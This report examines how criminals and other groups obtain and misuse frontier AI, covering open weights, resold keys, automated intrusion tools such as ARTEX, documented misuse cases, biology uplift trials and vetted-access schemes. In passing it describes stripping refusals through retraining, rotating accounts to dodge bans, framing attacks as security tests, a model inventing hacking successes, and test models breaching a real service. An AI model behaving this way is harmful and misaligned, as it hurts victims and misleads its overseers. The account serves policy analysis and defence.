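# International cooperation to keep frontier AI from criminals and other non-state actors

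## What is the problem, and why does it cross borders?

On 14 May 2026, during a US-China summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC (2026) that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for AI "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Lawder reported for Reuters the same day that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, to disrupt markets and the global financial system.

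Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. They can write, translate, program and carry out long tasks on a computer, and most of these skills serve good and bad purposes equally well. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software helps both the engineer who wants to repair them and the thief who wants to exploit them first. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. Kyle Chan puts the price of access at several hundred dollars in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. A criminal group therefore needs only access to a model,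 and governments have to work out how much of that access they can take away, and for how long.

### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Software passes text or images through layers of connected nodes, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. During training, the developer's algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and powerful enough computers can run the model.

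Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning that they run on the provider's computers and the weights stay there. Users send requests over the internet, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on their own examples, but the provider can monitor this too. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Llama 4, from Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers have legitimate reasons to release weights. Researchers with little money can study the models, speakers of small languages can adapt them, and a clinic can run one without sending patients' data to another company.

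Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Separate filters scan prompts and outputs, the provider's staff and software watch for suspicious patterns, and account checks establish roughly who the customer is. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers trying to bypass safeguards still succeed at a high rate. But the provider of a hosted model can at least fix a weakness for every user at once, and can close an account.

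Most of those safeguards are absent or removable when a model is open-weight. The filters are separate programs, so a person running the model at home can leave them out. The refusals are trained into the weights, but further training on harmful examples can remove them. Nobody else sees the person's requests, and the developer can't recall copies of the model. Stephen Casper, a contributor to the safety report, told a Washington seminar that developers of closed models have "a pretty rich toolkit" for making them safe (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*). He said the main bottleneck for open models is managing and governing risk.

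### Four routes to a capability

The simplest way for a criminal to get help from a frontier model is to open an ordinary account, perhaps under a false name, and make requests that look like honest work. The relevant restrictions are the provider's own identity checks, refusals, monitoring and account closures. Providers have difficulty telling customers apart because a security tester whom a company has hired to attack its own network asks for much the same help as a criminal. Anthropic analysed high-risk users of its models and found that the most dangerous differed from the rest in the techniques they asked about, not in whether they used an API or a coding tool. It expects those techniques to become a weaker signal as attackers build software around the model that chains many harmless-looking steps together.

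Resold or stolen access is harder for the provider to detect. A reseller opens accounts in bulk, or a thief copies the secret key that a legitimate customer's software uses to log in, so the name on the account is not that of the person using the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Providers can look for sudden changes in how an account is used and cancel leaked keys quickly, and customers can guard their keys better. Beyond that, the remedy is police work against the sellers, which depends on where the sellers live.

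A criminal who downloads an open-weight model needs no account. Nearly all the measures that could hinder this must be taken before release. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test how the model behaves after being deliberately retrained for harm, give it to small groups first, or withhold the weights. After release, websites that host models can remove copies. Bengio and colleagues think that this stops many casual users but that a determined one will find another copy. In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged it almost certain that most threat groups, apart from highly capable states, would concentrate on using or adapting commercial and open-source models.

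Estimates differ on how far downloadable models lag behind the newest hosted ones. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year in February 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, put it at only several months. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that limits on access to the strongest hacking models were already pointless. That seems too strong if the lag is real. Limiting access to hosted models delays the spread of a new capability rather than preventing it, but even a few months in which only vetted defenders have that capability are useful.

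Theft of the weights themselves would be the worst case. The thief would have the most capable model, could strip out its safeguards, and would be outside any provider's control. The only protection is the developer's own security, which includes hardware, buildings, staff vetting, and control over who can copy files. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case up to December 2025, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Some security improvements could be made quickly, while others, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years. Governments are presumably the attackers most able to steal weights, so an ordinary gang would be more likely to get them second-hand, after a leak or a sale.

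One route can also lead to another. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to give it similar abilities. Someone with enough ordinary or resold accounts can therefore copy some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights, then publish the new model for anyone to download.

### Why one country cannot block them alone

Suppose a man in one country uses an AI model to lock the files of a hospital in another. A company in a third country published the model, and he runs it on a server rented in a fourth. The developer's government could have set conditions on the release, the government of the country hosting the server can seize it, and the man's own government can arrect him. The hospital's government has the strongest reason to act, but it may be unable to do any of these things because its laws don't reach the developer or the attacker.

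If the model is hosted, the evidence is also scattered. The provider has a record of the requests but may never learn what came of them, while investigators at the hospital see the intrusion but don't know which model, if any, the attacker used. Chan raised the worse possibility that a group might make an attack on one country seem to come from another. Two rival governments could then confront each other over an attack neither of them carried out.

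Strict domestic rules do not solve this problem, because an attacker can choose the model or country with the weakest restrictions, which Chan calls safety arbitrage. If American companies tightened every account check, the Chinese open-weight models already on computers around the world would still work. Chinese rules also give no protection against misuse of an American hosted model whose provider has failed to detect a reseller.

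American and Chinese laboratories develop and operate the vast majority of the top models, as Chan observed, and the same two countries have the most powerful clusters of AI computers. This concentration gives some reason for hope, because a handful of companies under two governments can decide who gets a new capability first. Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan in the same collection, agreed that cooperation between the two countries is necessary but denied that it would be enough. Zheng compared AI with nuclear weapons, which controls on critical materials and technologies made harder for both states and non-state groups to acquire. AI has no such bottleneck once a model's weights are outside its developer's control, because models, computing power and data are spread across civilian businesses, often beyond effective state oversight. Qi Haotian, another contributor, added that many developing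 countries are heavily exposed to cybercrime but lack the capacity to enforce rules against it. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would do little to change that.

### Three aims that governments run together

Bessent's remark about models in the wrong hands was about who can get access to them. Later in the same interview, Bessent said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks on weaknesses in their systems and would share the resulting data with smaller banks. Policy debates tend to group restricting access, addressing weaknesses and pursuing offenders together as AI safety, but these tasks require different institutions and fail in different ways.

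Denying access means keeping a capability out of a would-be attacker's hands altogether. Helen Toner makes the main argument against relying on it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, so it is feasible to keep track of the few organisations that can afford it. But once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls steeply. The danger from a terrorist or a thief depends on access to a model at some fixed level, such as one that can help a novice break into a power grid, and that model stays dangerous long after the frontier has moved on. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to take an interest in anybody with a large enough plot of land. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective every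 year.

Toner instead proposes treating the interval between a capability's first appearance and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer", or time to prepare. On this view, limited restrictions are welcome because they lengthen the buffer. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more wary of restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think restrictions would delay the spread by a few months at most, and that a government determined to prevent it would have to license models and limit open weights, with no obvious place to stop. A single technical advance that made training cheaper could then undo these controls.

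On this view, the time should be spent making targets harder to hurt. In cybersecurity that mostly means familiar measures: a second proof of identity at login, networks divided so that an intruder cannot move freely, and backups kept offline. These work whichever model the attacker used and wherever it came from. Martin quotes the NCSC as finding that none of the weaknesses involved in the autumn 2026 attacks were new, which supports this approach. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made the general case two years earlier, arguing that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it obstructs useful applications along with harmful ones.

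If open-weight models trail by months, defenders have only months to prepare, and few hospitals or small banks can rebuild their systems in that time. The short lag therefore counts against the plan to use the delay well, as it does against denying access. Toner partly concedes this by allowing that the delay may prove too short. Everybody gains a little from a sturdier society, so each organisation has too little reason to pay for it. Bengio and colleagues also found hardly any concrete evidence on how well measures to strengthen society work against AI-related harm in particular.

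Detecting and punishing misuse is meant to make the capability risky to use, on the assumption that some criminals will have it. This requires records, which providers of hosted models have and publishers of open weights do not. Detecting misuse can conflict with restricting access. Very strict checks on hosted models might push serious criminals towards downloaded ones, where nobody keeps a log. A provider that quietly watches a suspicious account may learn more than one that closes it at once, but the customer may do damage in the meantime.

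### Who counts as a non-state actor

Bessent did not define "non-state actor". Taken literally, the term covers every private person and company, including Anthropic. In this field it is used more narrowly for a person or group not acting for a government, and here it mainly means criminals, terrorists and extremist groups. Chan similarly lists individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations among malicious non-state actors.

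The words "acting for" in the definition are hard to apply. A contractor might break into foreign networks on an intelligence service's orders during the day and use the same tools to extort companies in the evening. He acts for a government only in the first case, but the model's provider sees one account. A gang whose government tolerates it as long as it robs only foreigners takes no orders, so it is a non-state actor. But the only police force able to arrest its members has chosen not to, and a promise by that government to keep AI from criminals would be reliable only if it was willing to change that policy. Government hackers who steal money fall outside the definition if they steal to fund the state, but inside it if they steal for themselves. The theft looks the same to the bank either way, and investigators may need months to find out whom the money was for, if they ever do.

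Qi argues that state and non-state domains are connected, because models, skilled people and cloud computers pass between them. A protocol aimed only at non-state actors would also miss much of the danger, however well it worked. In Britain, state actors had overtaken criminal gangs as the main aggressors in nationally significant cyber incidents by 2026, according to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*. But the protocol's narrow scope may also make it negotiable. As Zheng argued, Washington and Beijing can try to keep dangerous capabilities from third parties without either having to limit its own AI development.

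## How do criminals and other groups use frontier AI?

Nobody sees the whole of criminal AI use, because the evidence of an attack is split between the model's provider and the victim. Security agencies often have to infer from traffic patterns that an attacker used a model. Controlled tests can measure how much a model helps, but the volunteers aren't criminals and the targets are simulated.

### The automated attacks of autumn 2026

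Much of the agencies' concern in the autumn of 2026 was about ARTEX, a free tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with the owner's permission to find its weak points. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX hands the work to AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one. The FBI's notice *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT among the options, as well as models such as DeepSeek and Kimi.

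Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reported that both criminals and states were using Artex, and that its developer, a Chinese security engineer, denied responsibility for its users' crimes. The developer removed the original from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies, altered versions and a paid edition stayed in circulation.

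The FBI found that some attackers had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, and that people with minimal technical skill could run several complex intrusions at once. In one campaign, thieves took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another went through a backup service run by the company ConnectWise and put more than 2,250 of its customers' systems at risk. The FBI's notice describes the attack as having "enabled access" to those systems, but the version reprinted six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) has "attempted sign-ins", so it is safer to read 2,250 as the number of systems that the attackers could reach or tried to enter. Researchers had also found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November, though some of these installations presumably belong to honest testers.

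Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the installations that attackers controlled. The FBI attributed this to their balance of ability and price, and to a lack of visible refusals when the user presented the work as a security test. This looks like safety arbitrage, though attackers might have chosen these models for their low prices alone. The prevalence of these models also means that many of the attacks probably didn't involve a frontier model in the strict sense, so tighter rules on the newest hosted models would have done little to stop them.

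The British evidence is similar. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which the NCSC published on 24 November after organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, describes cheap open models and illegal resellers. ARTEX was the most common tool, but the agency named five others and expected them to come and go. Martin reported that the agents work faster than human attackers without such tools, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now. The NCSC described "a marked rise" since September. The link to AI is fairly firm, because the agency was describing identifiable tools, but that phrase doesn't show how many attacks there were.

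On 5 December the FBI broadened its warning from ARTEX to AI-driven attacks in general. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, following an executive order from the Trump administration. Attackers had targeted organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, since at least October. The FBI did not identify the attackers or the American agencies they targeted, and announced no arrests (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. There is not enough information here to estimate how common such attacks are, or how many were the work of criminals.

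The FBI based its description of the attacks on victims' reports and its own investigations. It listed several signs that an attacker is using an AI agent, such as making decisions very fast, altering and retrying failed requests at once, and using newly found passwords immediately. Some ARTEX traffic contains the tool's name, which is strong evidence, but the FBI warned that attackers may change such labels. Speed is weaker evidence because ordinary scripts are also fast.

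### What Japan's 830 reports count

Japan has the most detailed figures. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access between 1 and 16 October 2026, compared with 303 in all of September and 166 in April. The daily rate rose about fivefold from September. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) put the total since April at 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year.

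These are reports from companies, which do not correspond one to one with attacks. According to the notes to the commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, the table behind the figures, companies must report suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones, and a firm and its contractor may both report the same event. The table sorts reports by the month they arrived, and the numbers are provisional. It leaves out leaks from public bodies and reports that go through other ministries, which removes most of finance and telecommunications. So the figure may overstate the number of attacks in the sectors it covers, but it understates the number for the country.

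Of the 830 breach reports, 588 involved no more than 100,000 people each and four involved more than ten million. In 197 cases, the company did not yet know how many people were affected. The often-quoted total of 260 million people since April can be twice Japan's population because it counts people once for each company that lost their data.

A single attack on a shared supplier can have many victims. On 13 November, attackers broke into KARTE, a service that the company Plaid runs for other businesses, causing data breaches at about 2,200 companies. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) also cited a private survey that found 237 breaches in November. Of these, 52 were at providers of cloud services for businesses, which had fewer than ten a month until the summer. The survey and the regulator count different things, so their respective figures of 237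 and 830 do not show that breaches declined.

Some of October's increase may also reflect better reporting. A minister publicly warned about the leaks on 6 October, and three days later the government issued an alert to companies that handle personal data. Firms that checked their systems as a result may have found older intrusions. This seems unlikely to explain the whole fivefold rise.

The commission's table does not record whether attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* reports only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people with AI tools. The firmest official link comes from Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, which judged on 26 October that attackers were highly likely to be using AI to examine targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The office said the attackers searched public web systems exhaustively, entered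 wherever they found an opening, and copied databases of personal information fairly quickly. Its judgement covers the wave as a whole and does not show that each of the 830 reports involved AI.

### Criminal cases from the developers' own reports

The role of AI is much less doubtful when the developer of a hosted model reports misuse, because its staff can read the criminal's requests and the model's answers. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

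Claude took part in nearly every stage. It looked for vulnerable systems, helped collect passwords and get further into the networks, and sorted through the stolen data. It then studied victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. According to Anthropic, one person had done work that would once have needed a team. The company's investigators discovered the operation on its own service, closed the accounts, built an automated filter to catch similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

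The same report describes a seller based in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays. The seller advertised kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, so the buyers would have chosen the victims. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have built or repaired the main parts of the software without the model. It closed the account, alerted its partners and added checks for people uploading or producing malicious code. It is hard to establish how many people the buyers attacked, because that happened outside Anthropic's service.

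*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI's June 2025 report, describes a more careful offender, a Russian-speaking programmer who used ChatGPT to fix and improve malicious software hidden in a fake copy of a tool for video-game players. The programmer opened accounts with temporary email addresses and used each for a single conversation, making one small improvement before switching to another account. Any one of those conversations might have passed for ordinary programming, but OpenAI's investigators linked the accounts and banned them. Samples of the software had reached the public, though OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely.

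Such cases are good evidence of what a model did, but much weaker evidence of how common the crimes are. A company can describe only the offenders it catches on its own service, and it chooses which cases to publish. It can't see criminals who run downloaded models. Given the FBI's finding about the models on attackers' ARTEX installations, Anthropic and OpenAI probably see a shrinking share of the problem.

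### State operations and a company test

Anthropic reported the most famous AI-run intrusion of 2025 in November that year. It believed with high confidence that the group responsible was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The model also made up some of its successes, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The operation is good evidence of what an agent could do at that time, but a poor guide to criminal use, because criminals usually have less money and expertise.

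The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 should not be counted as an AI-enabled crime. It was a failure to contain a test, and no criminal or hostile state was behind it, though readers could easily have taken it for a criminal attack at first. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out an intrusion from start to finish, reaching a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused the breach while the company was testing their hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

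It suggests that investigators can have trouble telling these categories apart. Hugging Face recognised an AI agent at once but could not say whose it was.

### Biological and chemical weapons

With biological and chemical weapons, the main concern is uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. The evidence comes from tests rather than crimes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) found that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice trying to make such a weapon.

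One reason for concern was OpenAI's o3 model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored about 44 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts. But the test measures only what the model can answer, and a beginner may not know what to ask it or how to act on the reply.

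Trials with human participants give more direct evidence of how much a model could help an attacker. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People who had only the internet averaged 25 per cent, while those who could also use the model, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stricter protection, and released it with more safeguards than its predecessors.

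*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Experts had taken four of the tests using only the internet, and the novices with models did better than them on three. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards to information that could be used for harm.

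In a laboratory trial, however, novices with access to language models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the randomised trial, held between June and August 2025, in which 153 participants attempted a series of tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from genetic material. Half could use language models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of the group with models (about four people) and 6.6 per cent of the group without (about five).

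So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for instance, 69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier. It is good evidence that a chatbot did not turn beginners into virologists in one summer, but it doesn't show how much a 2026 model would help someone with a biology degree.

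Someone who gets correct answers from an AI model still has much to do before they have a chemical or biological weapon. They need materials and equipment, and suppliers may ask questions about an order. Laboratory work takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, both of which beginners learn slowly. They then have to produce enough of the agent, keep it effective and spread it, all without being poisoned, infected or caught. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own facilities in the 1990s. It made the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo underground, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

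Models might lower some of these barriers, most obviously by helping someone work out why an experiment failed. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to judge how much the material obstacles still hold people back. Chemical weapons deserve more attention in this research, since the Aum case suggests that a group may find them easier to make than biological ones.

### Does AI make new attacks possible, or old ones cheaper?

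The evidence from real cybercrime mostly supports the second view. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the NCSC's annual review for 2026, judged that AI was unlikely to change what attackers want and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Three weeks before the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote that software companies were finding and repairing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation. The two accounts are compatible because attackers that autumn were mostly using security gaps that people had left, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between two programs, and did not need newly discovered flaws.

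The FBI's December notice describes much the same pattern, with AI agents combining several minor mistakes in an organisation's system configuration to gain administrative control. In some of the ARTEX intrusions, ordinary security software blocked the attackers when they tried to move on to more important machines. The NCSC thought that good basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

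AI can give criminals new abilities as well as make their existing work faster and cheaper. The British ransomware seller gained an ability he or she had lacked, even though the software itself was not new. For a hospital, the number of people who can carry out an attack matters as much as how ingenious the attack is. Speed matters too, because a security team that needs a day to respond will be too slow to stop an intruder who needs three hours. And when searching for weaknesses costs very little, attackers can examine small suppliers and neglected systems that were never worth a skilled person's time.

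Controlled tests also give evidence of abilities that the autumn's crimes did not require. On 1 December 2026, two AI models were reported to have solved Zero Energy, the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the institute had planted no flaw in the simulated network, so the models presumably had to find their own way in. The NCSC, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk. Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model earlier in the year because the model had similar skill at finding software flaws.

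A simulated network has no police and perhaps no alert defenders, and nobody has shown that the criminals using ARTEX have models of this quality. But if open-weight models trail the frontier by several months to a year, these criminals could have comparable models during 2027. The claim that AI only makes old attacks cheaper fits the known crimes of 2026 quite well but is a poor basis for predicting crimes in 2027.

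## How can access to company-run models be restricted?

A company that hosts its own models can choose its customers, limit what each may do, monitor their use and end their access. A government can also tell it whom to exclude. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government tried nearly all of these measures on one family of models, Claude Mythos and its public counterpart, Claude Fable. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

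### Checking who the customer is

An email address and a payment card prove little about a customer, because a criminal can use a made-up address and a stolen card. For some features, Anthropic asks for a physical identity document, such as a passport, and a live selfie, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. A contractor called Persona checks them. Anthropic can ban accounts that fail the check or try to connect from places it does not serve.

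Identity checks make it more expensive to open accounts in bulk, because each account needs a different real person. They do little to prevent the use of stolen keys, since the owner of the key has already passed the check. Resellers can also get around them by paying people to show their own passports. And checking someone's passport doesn't establish what they intend to do with the model.

### Vetted access for security work

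A provider that blocks criminals' requests tends to block honest security testers too. Anthropic tries to separate the two groups by relaxing a model's cybersecurity safeguards for customers who can show they do legitimate security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels since 6 October.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
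|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

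An individual applying for Defense Access must show identity documents and describe their work. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs proof that is harder to fake, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

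The programme protects against stolen keys better than an identity check does. Approved customers must replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a copied key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will not allow long-lived keys. The two higher levels also require staff background checks and the use of devices that the organisation controls.

However, customers attest to these controls themselves. A dishonest employee or an intruder at an approved firm would have access to a model with fewer safeguards through a reputable firm's account. Defense Access also seems fairly easy to get, given that it includes the Mythos models. It does not cover writing attack tools, but enforcing that limit depends on the remaining filters and on Anthropic noticing violations.

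Some honest applicants will be denied access for reasons they can't change. Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates, and the risk that somebody could divert the model's abilities or force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

OpenAI has its own trusted-access programme and limited one model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm that a provider turns down may lose business to a competitor with access, regardless of how good the firm's staff are.

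### The staged release of Claude Mythos

A provider can also release a model in stages, starting with the people best able to fix the flaws it finds. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks for many of them. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) called for haste because such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

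The first stage was Project Glasswing, in which eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. On 2 June it added 150 organisations in fields such as power, healthcare and communications, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new organisations were in 15 countries, but Anthropic told IDM, an Australian trade publication, that it would not name them or the countries.

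A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. In August Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 through partners' products and its own code-scanning service, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported. The October programme let any security team apply. Selected defenders therefore had access to a model of this class about two months before the public got a safeguarded one, and about six months before Anthropic opened applications for one with fewer safeguards.

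The first participants found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within weeks, according to IDM. This is good evidence that defenders can use a delay, though each flaw still has to be fixed and every user of the software has to install the fix. The delay also applies only to the company that chooses it. If a competitor had released an equally capable model in May without conditions, Glasswing would have achieved much less. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI also gave a new model only a limited release, on 26 June.

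### Monitoring and bans

Fable's safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It set them more cautiously for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days partly for that purpose.

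A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks unblock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak would unblock a whole class of harmful ones. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company still expects someone to find one eventually. It aims to ensure that jailbreaks are narrow or take substantial resources to develop, and to catch the people who use them.

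Monitoring has gaps even on a hosted model. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, so Anthropic has no stored conversations of theirs to search later. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that also sells access to Claude, does not yet let people review what the automated filters flag. Anthropic is planning a system that would run its automated checks on records in the customer's own storage.

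A banned user can open another account. The Russian-speaking programmer whom OpenAI caught in 2025 was already abandoning accounts after a single conversation. Bans probably work better against people who have put effort into one account, such as resellers with paying customers or users who have passed a vetting process.

### Sharing information about banned users

Someone banned by one provider can sign up with another the same day. Providers could make this harder by sharing details of banned customers, such as payment cards, device identifiers or a scrambled form of a passport number, and refusing anyone who matches. This would catch people who reuse an identity, which careful criminals avoid doing. It would also spread mistakes, because a researcher banned in error by one provider would lose access to all of them. Privacy laws may also limit what companies can share about people they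 only suspect.

Anthropic's published commitments are mostly to share information about methods of misuse, and they do not create a common list of banned customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) commits the company to telling the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to giving it threat reports before publication. It also commits the company to joining a federal clearinghouse for software flaws that a presidential order of 2 June established.

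Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. Sharing information about jailbreaks may well be more useful than sharing names, because a trick that works on one company's model may work on another's, and a company can describe it without identifying anybody.

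### The export control order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using that model or Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

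The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had used Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that all eight it tried could produce the demonstration. If that is right, the order kept hardly any new ability from criminals. A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities had led to the controls, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

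Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it fully lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

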